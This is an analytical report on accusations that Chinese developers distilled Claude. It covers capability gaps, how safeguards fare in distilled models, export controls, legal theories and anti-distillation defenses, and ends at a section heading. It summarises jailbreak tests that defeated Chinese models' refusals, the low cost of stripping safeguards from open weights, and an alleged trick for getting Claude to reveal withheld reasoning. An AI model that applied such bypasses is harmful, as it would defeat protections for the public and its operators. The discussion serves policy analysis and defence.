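*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the number of days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached each open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

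Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. According to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, the gap in Epoch AI's scores shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and then widened to about 9 by November 2025.

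The size of the gap and changes in it do not show what caused them. SCSP, which wants stronger action against distillation, acknowledges that benchmark scores cannot separate Chinese developers' own progress from what they gained by distilling. A small gap is also possible without distillation. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was only 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, compared with 95 days for Kimi K3 at its release, and Meta is not among the accused companies.

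The published gap may also be smaller than the real one. Raschka notes that laboratories may reach a score privately well before they release a model. Lambert thinks Chinese companies' approach to benchmarks makes them look somewhat closer to the frontier than they are. If he is right, Chinese developers have caught up less than the scores suggest, so there is less catching up for distillation to explain.

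### ByteDance's reported ban

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, offers a rare comparison with the companies accused of distillation. *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023* (Stan, 2026) recounts a report by The Information that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, forbade its researchers to distill competitors' models and accepted slower progress as a result. Models from several smaller Chinese companies that Anthropic accused have since overtaken ByteDance's. ByteDance is on neither Anthropic's list nor the agencies'. Its Doubao model also almost never named the wrong maker in Lee and colleagues' tests, as one would expect if the company enforced the ban.

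In December 2023 The Verge reported that ByteDance had used OpenAI's models while developing its own, against OpenAI's rules. ByteDance said it had removed the resulting data from its training set around mid-2023. That supports the reported date of the ban but also shows that the company had help from an American model when it started.

The comparison somewhat supports the view that distillation matters a lot. ByteDance is one of China's largest buyers of AI chips, so a lack of computing power does not easily explain why smaller companies passed it. But those companies may have had better ideas, or concentrated on programming while ByteDance worked on video and consumer apps. Zhang's willingness to accept slower progress shows that he expected the ban to slow ByteDance down, but nobody has published a measurement of its actual effect. The story also makes ByteDance look good, and the company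 has good reason to show Washington that it follows the rules.

Huxiu's commentary *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* ("The founders of Chinese large-model companies are politically foolish," 2026) attributes the ban to what ByteDance learned from its long dispute with the US government over TikTok. It also warns that a company that gives up distillation entirely loses a way to catch up. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that the end of distillation would be only a temporary setback, and that it would hurt independent labs more than big technology companies, which have large datasets of their own. If so, ByteDance gave up less than Moonshot or MiniMax would have, and its experience may understate how much those companies gain from distillation.

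### A comparison that would measure the effect

According to News Made Clear's *Chinese developers use US AI models to train domestic systems, Reuters reports* (2026), a Reuters review in November also left distillation's effect on the technology race uncertain. A controlled experiment could reduce that uncertainty. A developer would give two teams copies of the same base model and the same money, chips and time. One team would train its copy on Claude's replies. The other would use the best alternative, such as an open-weight teacher, paid experts or more reinforcement learning. The developer would then give both models the same further training and evaluate them on new, unpublished tests.

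The estimate depends on what the distilled model is compared with. A model trained on Claude's replies will almost always beat one that gets no extra training, but a developer without Claude would train its model some other way. If the distilled model finished 6 points ahead of one trained that other way, and frontier models were improving by 3 points a month, distillation would be worth about two months of progress.

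Only the accused companies could run this experiment with their real training methods. Anthropic could approximate it by taking an open-weight Chinese model released before a campaign and training it on a sample of the replies its developer is thought to have collected. If Anthropic published the scores, the number of exchanges and the results of the alternative, others could check whether "significant uplift" means two weeks or a year.

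Changes in access offer another test. If Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much harder to extract, researchers could compare how fast accused and unaccused Chinese developers improved before and after:

*Effect* = (*A*₂ − *A*₁) − (*B*₂ − *B*₁)

*A*₁ and *A*₂ are the accused developers' monthly gains on a test before and after the change, and *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the same gains for other developers, such as ByteDance. If the accused group slowed from 5 points a month to 3 while the others slowed from 4 to 3.5, the change would have reduced the accused group's gains by about 1.5 points a month. The result would be trustworthy only if the two groups' gains would otherwise have changed by the same amount. It would also underestimate the effect if the accused developers had saved up replies beforehand or switched to GPT or Gemini.

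## The arguments from safeguards and export controls

Anthropic argues that Chinese distillation of its models endangers American security. It says that distillation passes on a model's abilities, including dangerous ones, without the safeguards. This makes serious harm more likely, because the resulting models reach armies, police forces and, if the developer publishes the weights, anyone. Anthropic also argues that China's progress does not show that export controls on chips have failed, because Chinese developers copied much of it and copying on this scale itself takes advanced chips. It concludes that the United States should keep the controls or tighten them.

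### Whether dangerous abilities reach the student

In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that in its own research a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about either subject. Anthropic attributed this to general reasoning, which it said improves performance on nearly every task. It published no scores for this finding.

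The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) have tested Chinese models' hacking skills. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model was well behind the best American ones in July. On 41 tasks that involved attacking the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the strongest American models did so on 20 tasks on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for the weakness. If that is right, a model trained by distillation picks up general skills more easily than the hardest specialized ones.

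Moonshot said it had removed cyber-related material from the training data and reinforcement learning of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping general programming skills, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Yet in UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the model did about as well on three simulated networks as Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model from June. Each successful run cost about $42, according to Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026). The result supports Anthropic's view that hacking ability comes with general ability, but it doesn't show that Kimi's ability came from Claude. Anthropic had reported in September that it had seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5.

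According to Anthropic, Zhipu's researchers first tried to copy hacking skills from Claude Fable but gave up because its safeguards spoiled the results. They then allegedly copied the skills from another American laboratory's model. A model's safeguards can therefore limit which abilities a distiller obtains, even if the distilled model does not inherit those safeguards.

### What happens to the safeguards

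Claude's filters run as separate programs on Anthropic's servers, so a model trained on Claude's text cannot learn them. Claude is also trained to refuse harmful requests, but these refusals appear in its text only when someone makes such a request. A developer collecting solutions to programming problems has little reason to make one, or to keep any refusal it receives.

Experiments on smaller models suggest that a student's caution depends on what it trains on, and that distillation can weaken caution the student already had as well as add it. Gudibande and colleagues found that their models trained on ChatGPT's replies produced less toxic text than the base models they started from, so some of the teacher's restraint carried over. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found the opposite in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They took a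 version of Meta's Llama 2 that already refused harmful requests and trained it further on Alpaca, a harmless set of instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model. The share of harmful requests it answered rose from 0.3 to 16 percent.

A student model can also pick up traits from text unrelated to those traits. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues made a model favor owls and had it write lists of numbers. A student trained on the numbers named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. But this worked only when the teacher and student started from the same base model. Qwen and Kimi have their own base models, so they are unlikely to pick up Claude's caution this way.

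### How Chinese models respond to harmful requests

In February 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek's model had done worse than almost any other in Anthropic's tests on bioweapons, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing information that is hard to find elsewhere. He added that he did not think the models of the time were literally dangerous in this way. According to Huxiu, a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives DeepSeek-R1's score on a virology test as 38.6 percent, against a human average of 22.6 percent. A high score on such a test does not show that a model could help someone build a working weapon.

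That September, CAISI tested an updated R1 with a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests. R1 answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

Newer Chinese models refuse many more harmful requests when someone asks directly. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request, and *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with only 0.3 percent of such requests. But the researchers, at the safety organization FAR.AI, easily defeated both models' safeguards, and the models then complied almost every time.

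Zhipu's model had mixed results in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It refused most of 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak, but none of ten requests to build a working attack that didn't state a malicious purpose. Security researchers also build such attacks for good reasons, so a developer might allow such requests deliberately. On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered more often than the American models and less often than the other Chinese ones.

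### The developer's responsibility

Weak safeguards in a distilled model do not show that distillation weakened them. DeepSeek's models had no blocks in early 2025 but refused every direct request in May 2026, even though Anthropic accuses the company of copying Claude's reasoning between those dates. DeepSeek's own safety training is the most likely reason for the improvement. A better test would compare the accused developers' models with equally capable ones from a company such as ByteDance, which reportedly banned distillation. If ByteDance's models were just as easy to misuse, distillation would be a poor explanation for the weak safeguards.

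Chinese developers also know how to train a model to avoid a subject. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek tried to do this for censored political subjects with Claude's help, and a company that can do that can also train a model to avoid questions about pathogens. Chinese institutions have shown some interest in AI safety. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that a Chinese research institute tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025 and rated nine of them medium risk. In October 2026, the Chinese government proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware, ChinaTechNews reported.

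Anthropic's argument is stronger as a claim about timing. An American laboratory develops its safeguards over years, alongside the abilities they are meant to limit. A distiller can copy some of those abilities in weeks but still has to do the safety work. Amodei has said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods, so a distiller could catch up on safety too if it chose to.

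A developer's good intentions matter much less once it publishes a model's weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on China, put the cost of stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model at a few thousand dollars in computing. UK AISI points out that nobody can recall a model after its release. Both points also apply to open-weight models from Meta, Amazon or OpenAI, so they are an argument against publishing the weights of any very capable model, regardless of who trained it or on what data.

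Distillation can make such a model appear sooner. In July, UK AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Defenders can use that lag to repair their software. If distillation cut the lag for a dangerous ability from seven months to five, they would have two fewer months to do so.

### Armies, police and criminals

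There is good evidence that the accused companies' models reach the Chinese state. Just Security cites research by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, that found dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. The police software developers whose requests DeepSeek allegedly forwarded to Claude were building a tool to compare people's movements with police records by national ID number.

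Missing safeguards make little difference to users such as armies, which can ask a domestic developer for an unrestricted model or remove the restrictions themselves. Armies benefit from a model's abilities, so distillation matters only if it improved them. They can also get abilities from other models. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on Meta's Llama, which anyone could download.

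Safeguards matter more against criminals, who have less expertise and nobody to build a model for them. The House committees describe breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. But criminals also use Claude. Anthropic's report accusing Chinese companies of distillation also describes suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters who used Claude in their attacks. After breaking into one software company, they took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A fair comparison is therefore between imperfect safeguards and ones that users can remove. Anthropic could at least detect those criminals, ban them and pass information to the authorities, whereas someone running a downloaded model has no account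 for its publisher to close.

### Amodei's essay of January 2025

Anthropic first made its second argument in response to the shock over DeepSeek's R1, which appeared to rival OpenAI's best reasoning model at a fraction of the cost. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because its engineers were learning to achieve more with fewer resources. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* likewise warned that controls can push a rival to innovate in ways that erode the American advantage.

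In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei replied that DeepSeek's low costs fitted the industry's usual trend, in which costs fall fourfold each year. He judged V3 to be about a factor of two worse than American models from a year earlier, so a cost roughly eight times lower would have been on trend. DeepSeek reported a cost of about $6 million for V3, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's". If that meant $30 million to $40 million, V3 was five to seven times cheaper.

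He also denied that DeepSeek was short of chips. It reportedly had about 50,000, worth around $1 billion, which was perhaps a third to a half as many as a large American laboratory had. Some were types the United States had not banned, some had probably arrived before a ban, and others appeared to have been smuggled. He argued that the controls could not stop smuggling on that scale but could keep China from getting the millions of chips that the most powerful AI models would need in 2026 and 2027.

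This reasoning did not rely on distillation. In a footnote, Amodei took no position on reports that DeepSeek had distilled Western models and said he would take the company at its word about its training. A week later, he told ChinaTalk that he had not looked closely at the evidence. He called DeepSeek's staff talented engineers and its innovations genuine.

| Date | Anthropic's explanation of Chinese progress | Position on chips |
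|---|---|---|
| January 2025 (Amodei) | Falling costs, talented engineers, about 50,000 chips | Enforce the controls well and ban the H20 |
| July 2025 (Anthropic) | None given | Keep the H20 under control |
| February 2026 (Anthropic) | "In significant part", abilities extracted from American models | Distillation strengthens the case for controls |

The explanation changed while the policy stayed the same. One reason for the change is that by February 2026 Anthropic had found what it believed were large campaigns against Claude. Both explanations can be right, because the first was about models from the winter of 2024–25 and the second was about later ones.

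Amodei had written that the period in which several companies could make good reasoning models would end rapidly as training became more expensive. But the gap between DeepSeek and American companies did not widen. He put DeepSeek's V3 seven to ten months behind American models, and in May 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. Distillation could explain this, but so could weak export controls. The US government let H20 sales resume in 2025 and eased its review of sales of the stronger H200 in January 2026. Just Security also reported that, according to a senior official, DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips. The strict controls that Amodei wanted have therefore never been properly tested.

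Even if Chinese developers copied a great deal, that would only remove a piece of evidence against the export controls, not show that the controls work. Supporters can credit the controls when Chinese progress is slow and blame copying when it is fast, so they should say in advance what would change their minds. One such result could be a Chinese developer keeping pace with American ones for a year or two with few advanced chips and no access to American models' outputs.

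### How many chips copying takes

The weakest step in the argument is Anthropic's claim that extraction at scale "requires access to advanced chips". Claude runs on chips operated by Anthropic or its cloud providers, so the distiller needs its own chips only to train on the text. The rough estimate for Alibaba's exchanges from May to July is 300 billion tokens, about 2 percent of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. That pretraining took 2,048 chips a little under two months. Training a model of that size once on all 300 billion tokens would take the same chips about a day. A larger model or repeated passes would take longer, but still far less time than pretraining.

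Anthropic would have a stronger argument if it said that a developer needs chips to make good use of what it copies. The developer would still have to use its own chips for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Export controls can limit both, though they do little to limit the copying.

### If abilities leak through outputs

The same facts also support the rival conclusion that chip controls protect less than their supporters claim. Anthropic came close to conceding this in February 2026, when it wrote that distillation attacks "undermine" the controls. A few sentences later, it concluded that the attacks reinforce the case for the controls.

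Both can be true, depending on how distillation and chips combine. Suppose controls cut a Chinese developer's computing power from 50 units to 10. If training on Claude's replies makes each unit 1.5 times as productive, the developer has the equivalent of 15 units with controls and 75 without, so the controls still reduce its effective power by a factor of five. But if the replies bring any competent laboratory to within three months of the model it distills, however few chips it has, the controls preserve a lead of three months at most. Kimi K3's failure on the hardest hacking tasks fits the first case better, while the second fits the fact that Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones despite their developers having much less computing power.

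Controls also limit how widely China can use a model once it exists. Anthropic argued in July 2025 that reasoning models improve when they get more computing power for each task, which the H20 is good at supplying. In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls*, a reader wrote that China could probably steal the first extremely powerful models almost immediately but might not have enough computing power to compete with them. This defense of the controls holds even if abilities leak, because it doesn't depend on where a model came from. But it applies to an army or a national economy that wants to run millions of copies, not to a criminal who needs only one, so export controls are a poor remedy for much of the harm in the safeguards argument.

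Nvidia, which sells the chips, argues that restrictions send Chinese customers to its rival Huawei. Amodei accepted in the ChinaTalk interview that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, but he thought that was too late to matter because the critical period would end by 2030. Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* presents a Chinese engineer's rebuttal to Amodei's essay.

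### The charge of self-interest

Both arguments suit Anthropic, because tighter controls would hold back its Chinese competitors and fear of models without safeguards makes a closed model like Claude more attractive than a cheap downloadable one. The Chinese editors who introduced the think tank's report on Huxiu wrote that such claims of a threat ultimately serve to lobby the US government to suppress China. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* summed up Amodei's essay as a plea for all-powerful AI to be in American hands rather than Chinese ones. On LessWrong, a reader asked whether Amodei had deliberately played down DeepSeek's achievement by leaving out R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone.

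Amodei wrote that the export controls are "not a way to duck the competition". He told ChinaTalk that American companies could spend perhaps six months of a two-year lead making their models safe, time they could not spare if China were level with them. Outsiders can judge that reason by whether Anthropic slows down for safety while it is ahead. If it never does, the lead will have mainly served its business.

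Anthropic's claims may be true even though they serve its interests, but those interests are a reason to look for other evidence, and one of the two arguments has more of it than the other. Anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.2 and repeat CAISI's tests. CAISI has a stake too, since it belongs to the department that enforces the chip controls, and the commerce secretary announced its 2025 results as proof that "American AI dominates". But it also publishes findings favorable to Chinese models. It found GLM-5.2 harder to hijack than other open-weight models, and DeepSeek V4 cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. No comparable outside test supports Anthropic's claims that a student model acquires dangerous abilities from harmless exchanges and that much of China's progress came from copying, so Anthropic's interest in the outcome should count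 for more in judging them.

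## Whether unauthorized distillation is theft

The dangers Anthropic describes would be just as great if Chinese developers had obtained Claude's replies lawfully. But its accusations get much of their force from the idea that these companies stole something, and critics answer that Anthropic built Claude from other people's writing.

Theft usually means taking property so that its owner no longer has it, and Anthropic still has Claude after someone distills it. But American law also recognizes theft of trade secrets, and a jury convicted Linwei Ding of that crime even though Google still had all its documents. That law is harder to apply to distillation, because a trade secret has to be secret and Anthropic sells Claude's replies to anyone it accepts as a customer.

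### Which part of Anthropic's definition matters

Anthropic defines illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to reproduce one model's abilities in another without permission from the first model's owner.

Suppose a university group asks Claude 1,000 hard questions, trains a small model on the answers and publishes both. The project is neither covert nor industrial in scale, so it falls outside the definition even if it breaks Anthropic's terms. The s1 experiment showed that scale is a poor measure of how much ability a student model gains, but scale is some evidence of a commercial purpose.

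A company might instead open an account in its own name, pay full price and train a competing model on five million replies, hiding only its purpose. If hiding its purpose makes the distillation covert, then almost every deliberate breach of the terms is covert, since few customers announce one. Otherwise, the company has broken a contract but has not committed illicit distillation, even though Anthropic may lose as many customers as it would to covert distillation.

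A developer that buys conversation logs, as SenseTime allegedly did, doesn't have to deceive Anthropic. Variant, an investment firm that favors distillation as a check on the largest laboratories, says in its legal analysis *License to Distill* that Anthropic's terms give customers whatever rights exist in Claude's replies. A programmer who knowingly sells such conversations can fairly claim to be selling their own text, although the terms also forbid helping others train a competitor.

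American companies distill each other's models too. According to TechRound, Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's technology to train its own models, and that AI companies generally distill one another. Anthropic's definition does not mention nationality, but nationality affects who meets it. Anthropic refuses to serve Chinese developers, so they have to disguise themselves before sending a first request, while an American developer can open an ordinary account and break only one term.

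Deception about identity separates the alleged campaigns from an ordinary breach of contract. But *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped found, describes covert access and broken terms as "often" accompanying adversarial distillation, so a developer could apparently commit it without either. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, objects that the idea of theft has no limit if it covers every breach of a company's terms. Lee (2026), in *The Law of Knowledge Distillation*, likewise writes that the legal stakes depend on how the developer got access to the teacher model and what limits governed that access.

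### What Anthropic could claim in an American court

Anthropic is not publicly known to have sued any of the seven developers. Courts have not decided whether distillation violates the main federal trade secrets law, as the litigator Sarah Tishler explained in Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. Any case would have to rely on rulings about other kinds of copying.

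**Breach of contract.** Anthropic would have to show that a developer accepted its terms, broke them and caused damage. The terms forbid customers from training competing models, giving false account details or reselling access. They bind only those who agreed to them, so Anthropic could sue a reseller but would struggle against a developer that only bought the reseller's logs. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* adds that when requests come through proxies and scattered accounts, it is hard to prove who acted, what they intended and what measurable harm they caused.

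A developer could also argue that federal copyright law overrides the ban on training. In 2024 Judge William Alsup dismissed a suit by the social network X against Bright Data, which collects data from websites. He held that X could not use standard terms to give itself an owner's control over posts that belonged to its users. Anthropic is in a similar position because it gives customers the rights in Claude's replies but restricts how they use those replies.

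Anthropic has made much the same argument in its own defense. Reddit sued it in June 2025 for allegedly collecting users' posts in breach of Reddit's user agreement. Anthropic answered that the contract claim was not "qualitatively different" from a copyright claim, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shifts Reddit’s AI Scraping Lawsuit to Federal Court* (2025). A federal judge disagreed in March 2026 and sent the case back to state court, according to Crowell & Moring's *State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted by Federal Copyright Act* (2026). That ruling would help Anthropic against a distiller, but Variant notes that Anthropic has since raised the argument again in state court.

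**Computer fraud.** The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, prohibits accessing a computer without authorization. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a customer who misuses access that Anthropic granted has probably not violated the act. A customer who returns under a false name after being banned is more likely to have violated it. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had used others' credentials to extract protected records from a state website.

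This claim depends on facts like Alibaba's alleged switch to a second group of accounts after Anthropic banned the first. Anthropic would still have to prove that Alibaba, and not just a reseller, was behind the new accounts. A civil claim also requires at least $5,000 in losses, and courts disagree about whether the cost of investigating an intruder and strengthening defenses counts toward that sum.

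To claim trade secret theft, Anthropic would need to identify information that it had taken reasonable care to keep secret and that the developer who distilled its model acquired by improper means. The trade secret statute counts misrepresentation as improper, which could cover false accounts. But Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* points out that reverse engineering (studying a product to learn how it works) is a proper means. The model's ordinary replies are also not secret, since any customer can get them.

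Anthropic could argue that millions of replies together reveal something that no single reply does. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, an appeals court held that using software to collect millions of insurance quotes could be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote. But those quotes came from a private database, and collecting enough of them reproduced part of it, whereas Claude's replies do not reproduce its weights.

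Anthropic has a better claim over Claude's hidden reasoning than over its ordinary replies. In July 2026, Sokhansanj wrote that the legal position would differ if distillers could obtain a model's full private reasoning, but that there was no evidence of this. Two months later, Anthropic reported that it had happened. Claude's customers receive a coded reference to the reasoning, which Anthropic's servers use to look up the original in later requests. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. Because Anthropic had deliberately withheld that text, it is much easier to call secret than an ordinary reply. A court would still have to decide whether reasoning that Claude wrote about a customer's own problem is valuable because it is secret.

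**Copyright** is Anthropic's weakest claim, because American copyright requires a human author and Claude wrote the replies. Copyright does protect the software Anthropic's employees wrote, but a distiller never sees it. Sokhansanj warns against extending copyright to model outputs, since AI companies would then control later uses of text they did not write.

Someone who pays for Claude with a stolen card takes money from the cardholder, the bank or Anthropic. Someone who uses a stolen access key can leave the key's owner with the bill. Both are theft in the ordinary sense, regardless of what the person does with Claude's replies.

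A fully paid account opened under a false name is a harder case. Federal wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property through lies. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a defendant can be guilty without intending to cause the victim a financial loss, so paying full price would not be a complete defense. But the defendants there had obtained money, and it is unclear whether Claude's replies would count as property. Prosecutors would also have to show that the developer took part in its reseller's lies.

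### Judgments that may not reach China

Variant describes Anthropic's likely position against Chinese laboratories as "a right without a remedy". The United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's civil judgments, and Chinese law restricts companies from giving foreign courts data stored in China. Alibaba is more exposed than most because an American court might reach some of its assets. According to Uren, Anthropic pointed out in its June letter that Alibaba is listed on the New York Stock Exchange and does business in the United States. Pending bills and sanctions could penalize the other companies without a trial.

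Calling distillation theft could affect companies in the United States most. Variant expects the leading American laboratories to turn against domestic competitors that distill open-weight Chinese models. It says Thinking Machines used such distillation for its Inkling model. People who buy stolen goods generally have to return them, even if they bought them honestly. If the law treated abilities learned from Claude the same way, anyone who trained a model on Kimi's outputs could be liable for what Moonshot did. If the wrong is instead the use of false accounts, only the people who used or arranged them are responsible.

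### Anthropic and other people's books

Lichtenberg reported that after Anthropic's first accusations, commentators quickly pointed to the company's own disputes over training data. Futurism's *Pointing Fingers* accused Google of "palpable" hypocrisy for complaining about distillation after years of training its models on websites without paying copyright holders.

The best-documented case against Anthropic is *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which the writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson brought in 2024. Anthropic had bought printed books, torn off the bindings and scanned the pages, according to the *Order on Fair Use* from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. It had also downloaded millions of books from pirate sites. Publishers Weekly's *Federal Judge Rules AI Training Is Fair Use in Anthropic Copyright Case* lists Books3, Library Genesis and Pirate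 Library Mirror among Anthropic's sources.

Alsup, the judge in X's suit against Bright Data, ruled in June 2025 that training Claude on the books was fair use, the exception in American law that allows some copying without permission. But he found that keeping the pirated copies in a permanent library was not fair use. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025) quotes him as calling such piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even when a company uses the copies only for training and then discards them. He did not base his decision on that rule, because Anthropic had kept pirated books even after deciding never to train on them again.

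Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. The legal maximum for willful infringement is $150,000 per work, or about $72 billion for the 482,460 works on the settlement list. A different judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026, according to CADE's *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors* (2026). Authors and publishers had claimed 440,490 of the works, which left about $3,100 per claimed work after legal fees and costs, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). Three appeals followed, two from law firms that wanted a share of the fees. Anthropic's deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, emphasized the other half of Alsup's ruling, that training on books is fair use, in Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026).

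Other copyright owners are still suing. In December 2025 the journalist John Carreyrou and other writers accused Anthropic and five other AI companies of a "deliberate act of theft", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers* (2025). Law360's *Anthropic Pilfered Elvis Presley Songs To Train AI, Suit Says* describes a suit seeking nearly $50 million over the lyrics of 274 songs. The suit alleges that Claude also generates infringing text.

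### How far Anthropic can answer the charge

Anthropic's defenders can reply that a model learns from books without replacing them, while a distiller lies to get access to a model and then builds a substitute for it. Alsup's ruling supports the point about substitution. He compared Claude to a reader who hopes to become a writer, and Loeb & Loeb's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) quotes his finding that Anthropic had not trained it to "replicate or supplant" the books. The authors who sued had not alleged that Claude's replies infringed their work, according to the US Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*. A Chinese programming model trained on Claude's code, by contrast, competes with Claude directly. Anthropic can therefore defend its training on books and object to distillation without contradicting itself.

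Writers also fear competition from AI, however, which makes the difference smaller. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, the judge in Ding's case, decided a similar suit against Meta. He wrote that training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because models can flood the market with competing works. He ruled for Meta only because the authors had not presented good evidence of that harm. Building a competing product is also not wrong in itself, and companies often study each other's products to do it.

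The point about deception helps Anthropic less. Downloading a book from a pirate site doesn't require a false name, but it is still unlawful, and many of the books were for sale, while Claude was not for sale to Chinese developers. Reddit also accuses Anthropic of bypassing technical safeguards and misrepresenting its compliance with Reddit's rules. If Reddit proves this, Anthropic will have done something close to what it accuses the Chinese developers of doing.

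The accused companies also want some control over their work. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights under a license that requires larger companies to make a separate deal before selling access to the model. Moonshot can therefore hardly argue that a developer has no right to set conditions on a model's use.

Alsup judged how Anthropic got the books separately from how it used them, and the same approach would suit distillation. Anthropic paid to settle the piracy claims and kept selling Claude. Chinese developers would have to pay damages for any false accounts and stolen keys they used, but could keep offering Qwen and Kimi unless Anthropic proved that the training itself was also unlawful.

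## Technical defenses and government measures against distillation

A lawsuit comes after the copying is done, and an American judgment may not be enforceable against a company in China. AI companies have therefore put most of their effort into making their models harder to distill. The US government has promised to share intelligence with them, and members of Congress have proposed sanctions. Every technical defense affects some honest customers, because requests meant to collect training data often look the same as ordinary work requests.

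### Accounts, requests and identities

In February 2026, Anthropic said it had built software to recognize distillation in API traffic and to find accounts that act together. It gave the example of a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Any business might send such a prompt once, but is unlikely to send tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts.

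The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to watch for subscriptions with unusually heavy use, new accounts that immediately run at their limit, and traffic on the scale of a large enterprise. A legitimate start-up that uses a team of AI agents from its first day could show all three signs. Finding these patterns also requires a company to keep and compare its customers' records, so even customers it does not suspect lose some privacy.

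Other software checks individual requests. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, 许's Chinese summary of an update that Anthropic published on 12 October 2026, describes a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. Anthropic says the classifier mistakenly blocks less than 0.1 percent of harmless requests.

That rate is low, but because most requests are harmless, the classifier can still block many of them by mistake. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an extraction attempt and the classifier catches 90 percent of them. Out of a million requests, it would stop 900 attempts and, at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, 999 harmless requests, so more than half of the blocked requests would be harmless. At a rate of 0.01 percent, only about a tenth would be. Both rates are consistent with Anthropic's figure, which depends on Anthropic's own judgment of which requests were harmless.

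Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for requests that its safeguards block, as long as the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1 percent. It also sets stricter usage limits for accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. Both measures make repeated attempts more expensive, but honest developers also have to pay when the classifier blocks their requests by mistake.

Identity checks are meant to make banned accounts harder to replace. In February, Anthropic tightened them for educational accounts, security research programs and start-ups, because people setting up fraudulent accounts exploited these routes most often. Genuine students and new companies must now provide more proof of identity, although they may have the fewest documents. The checks establish who opened an account, but not who will eventually read Claude's replies.

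### Protecting the reasoning

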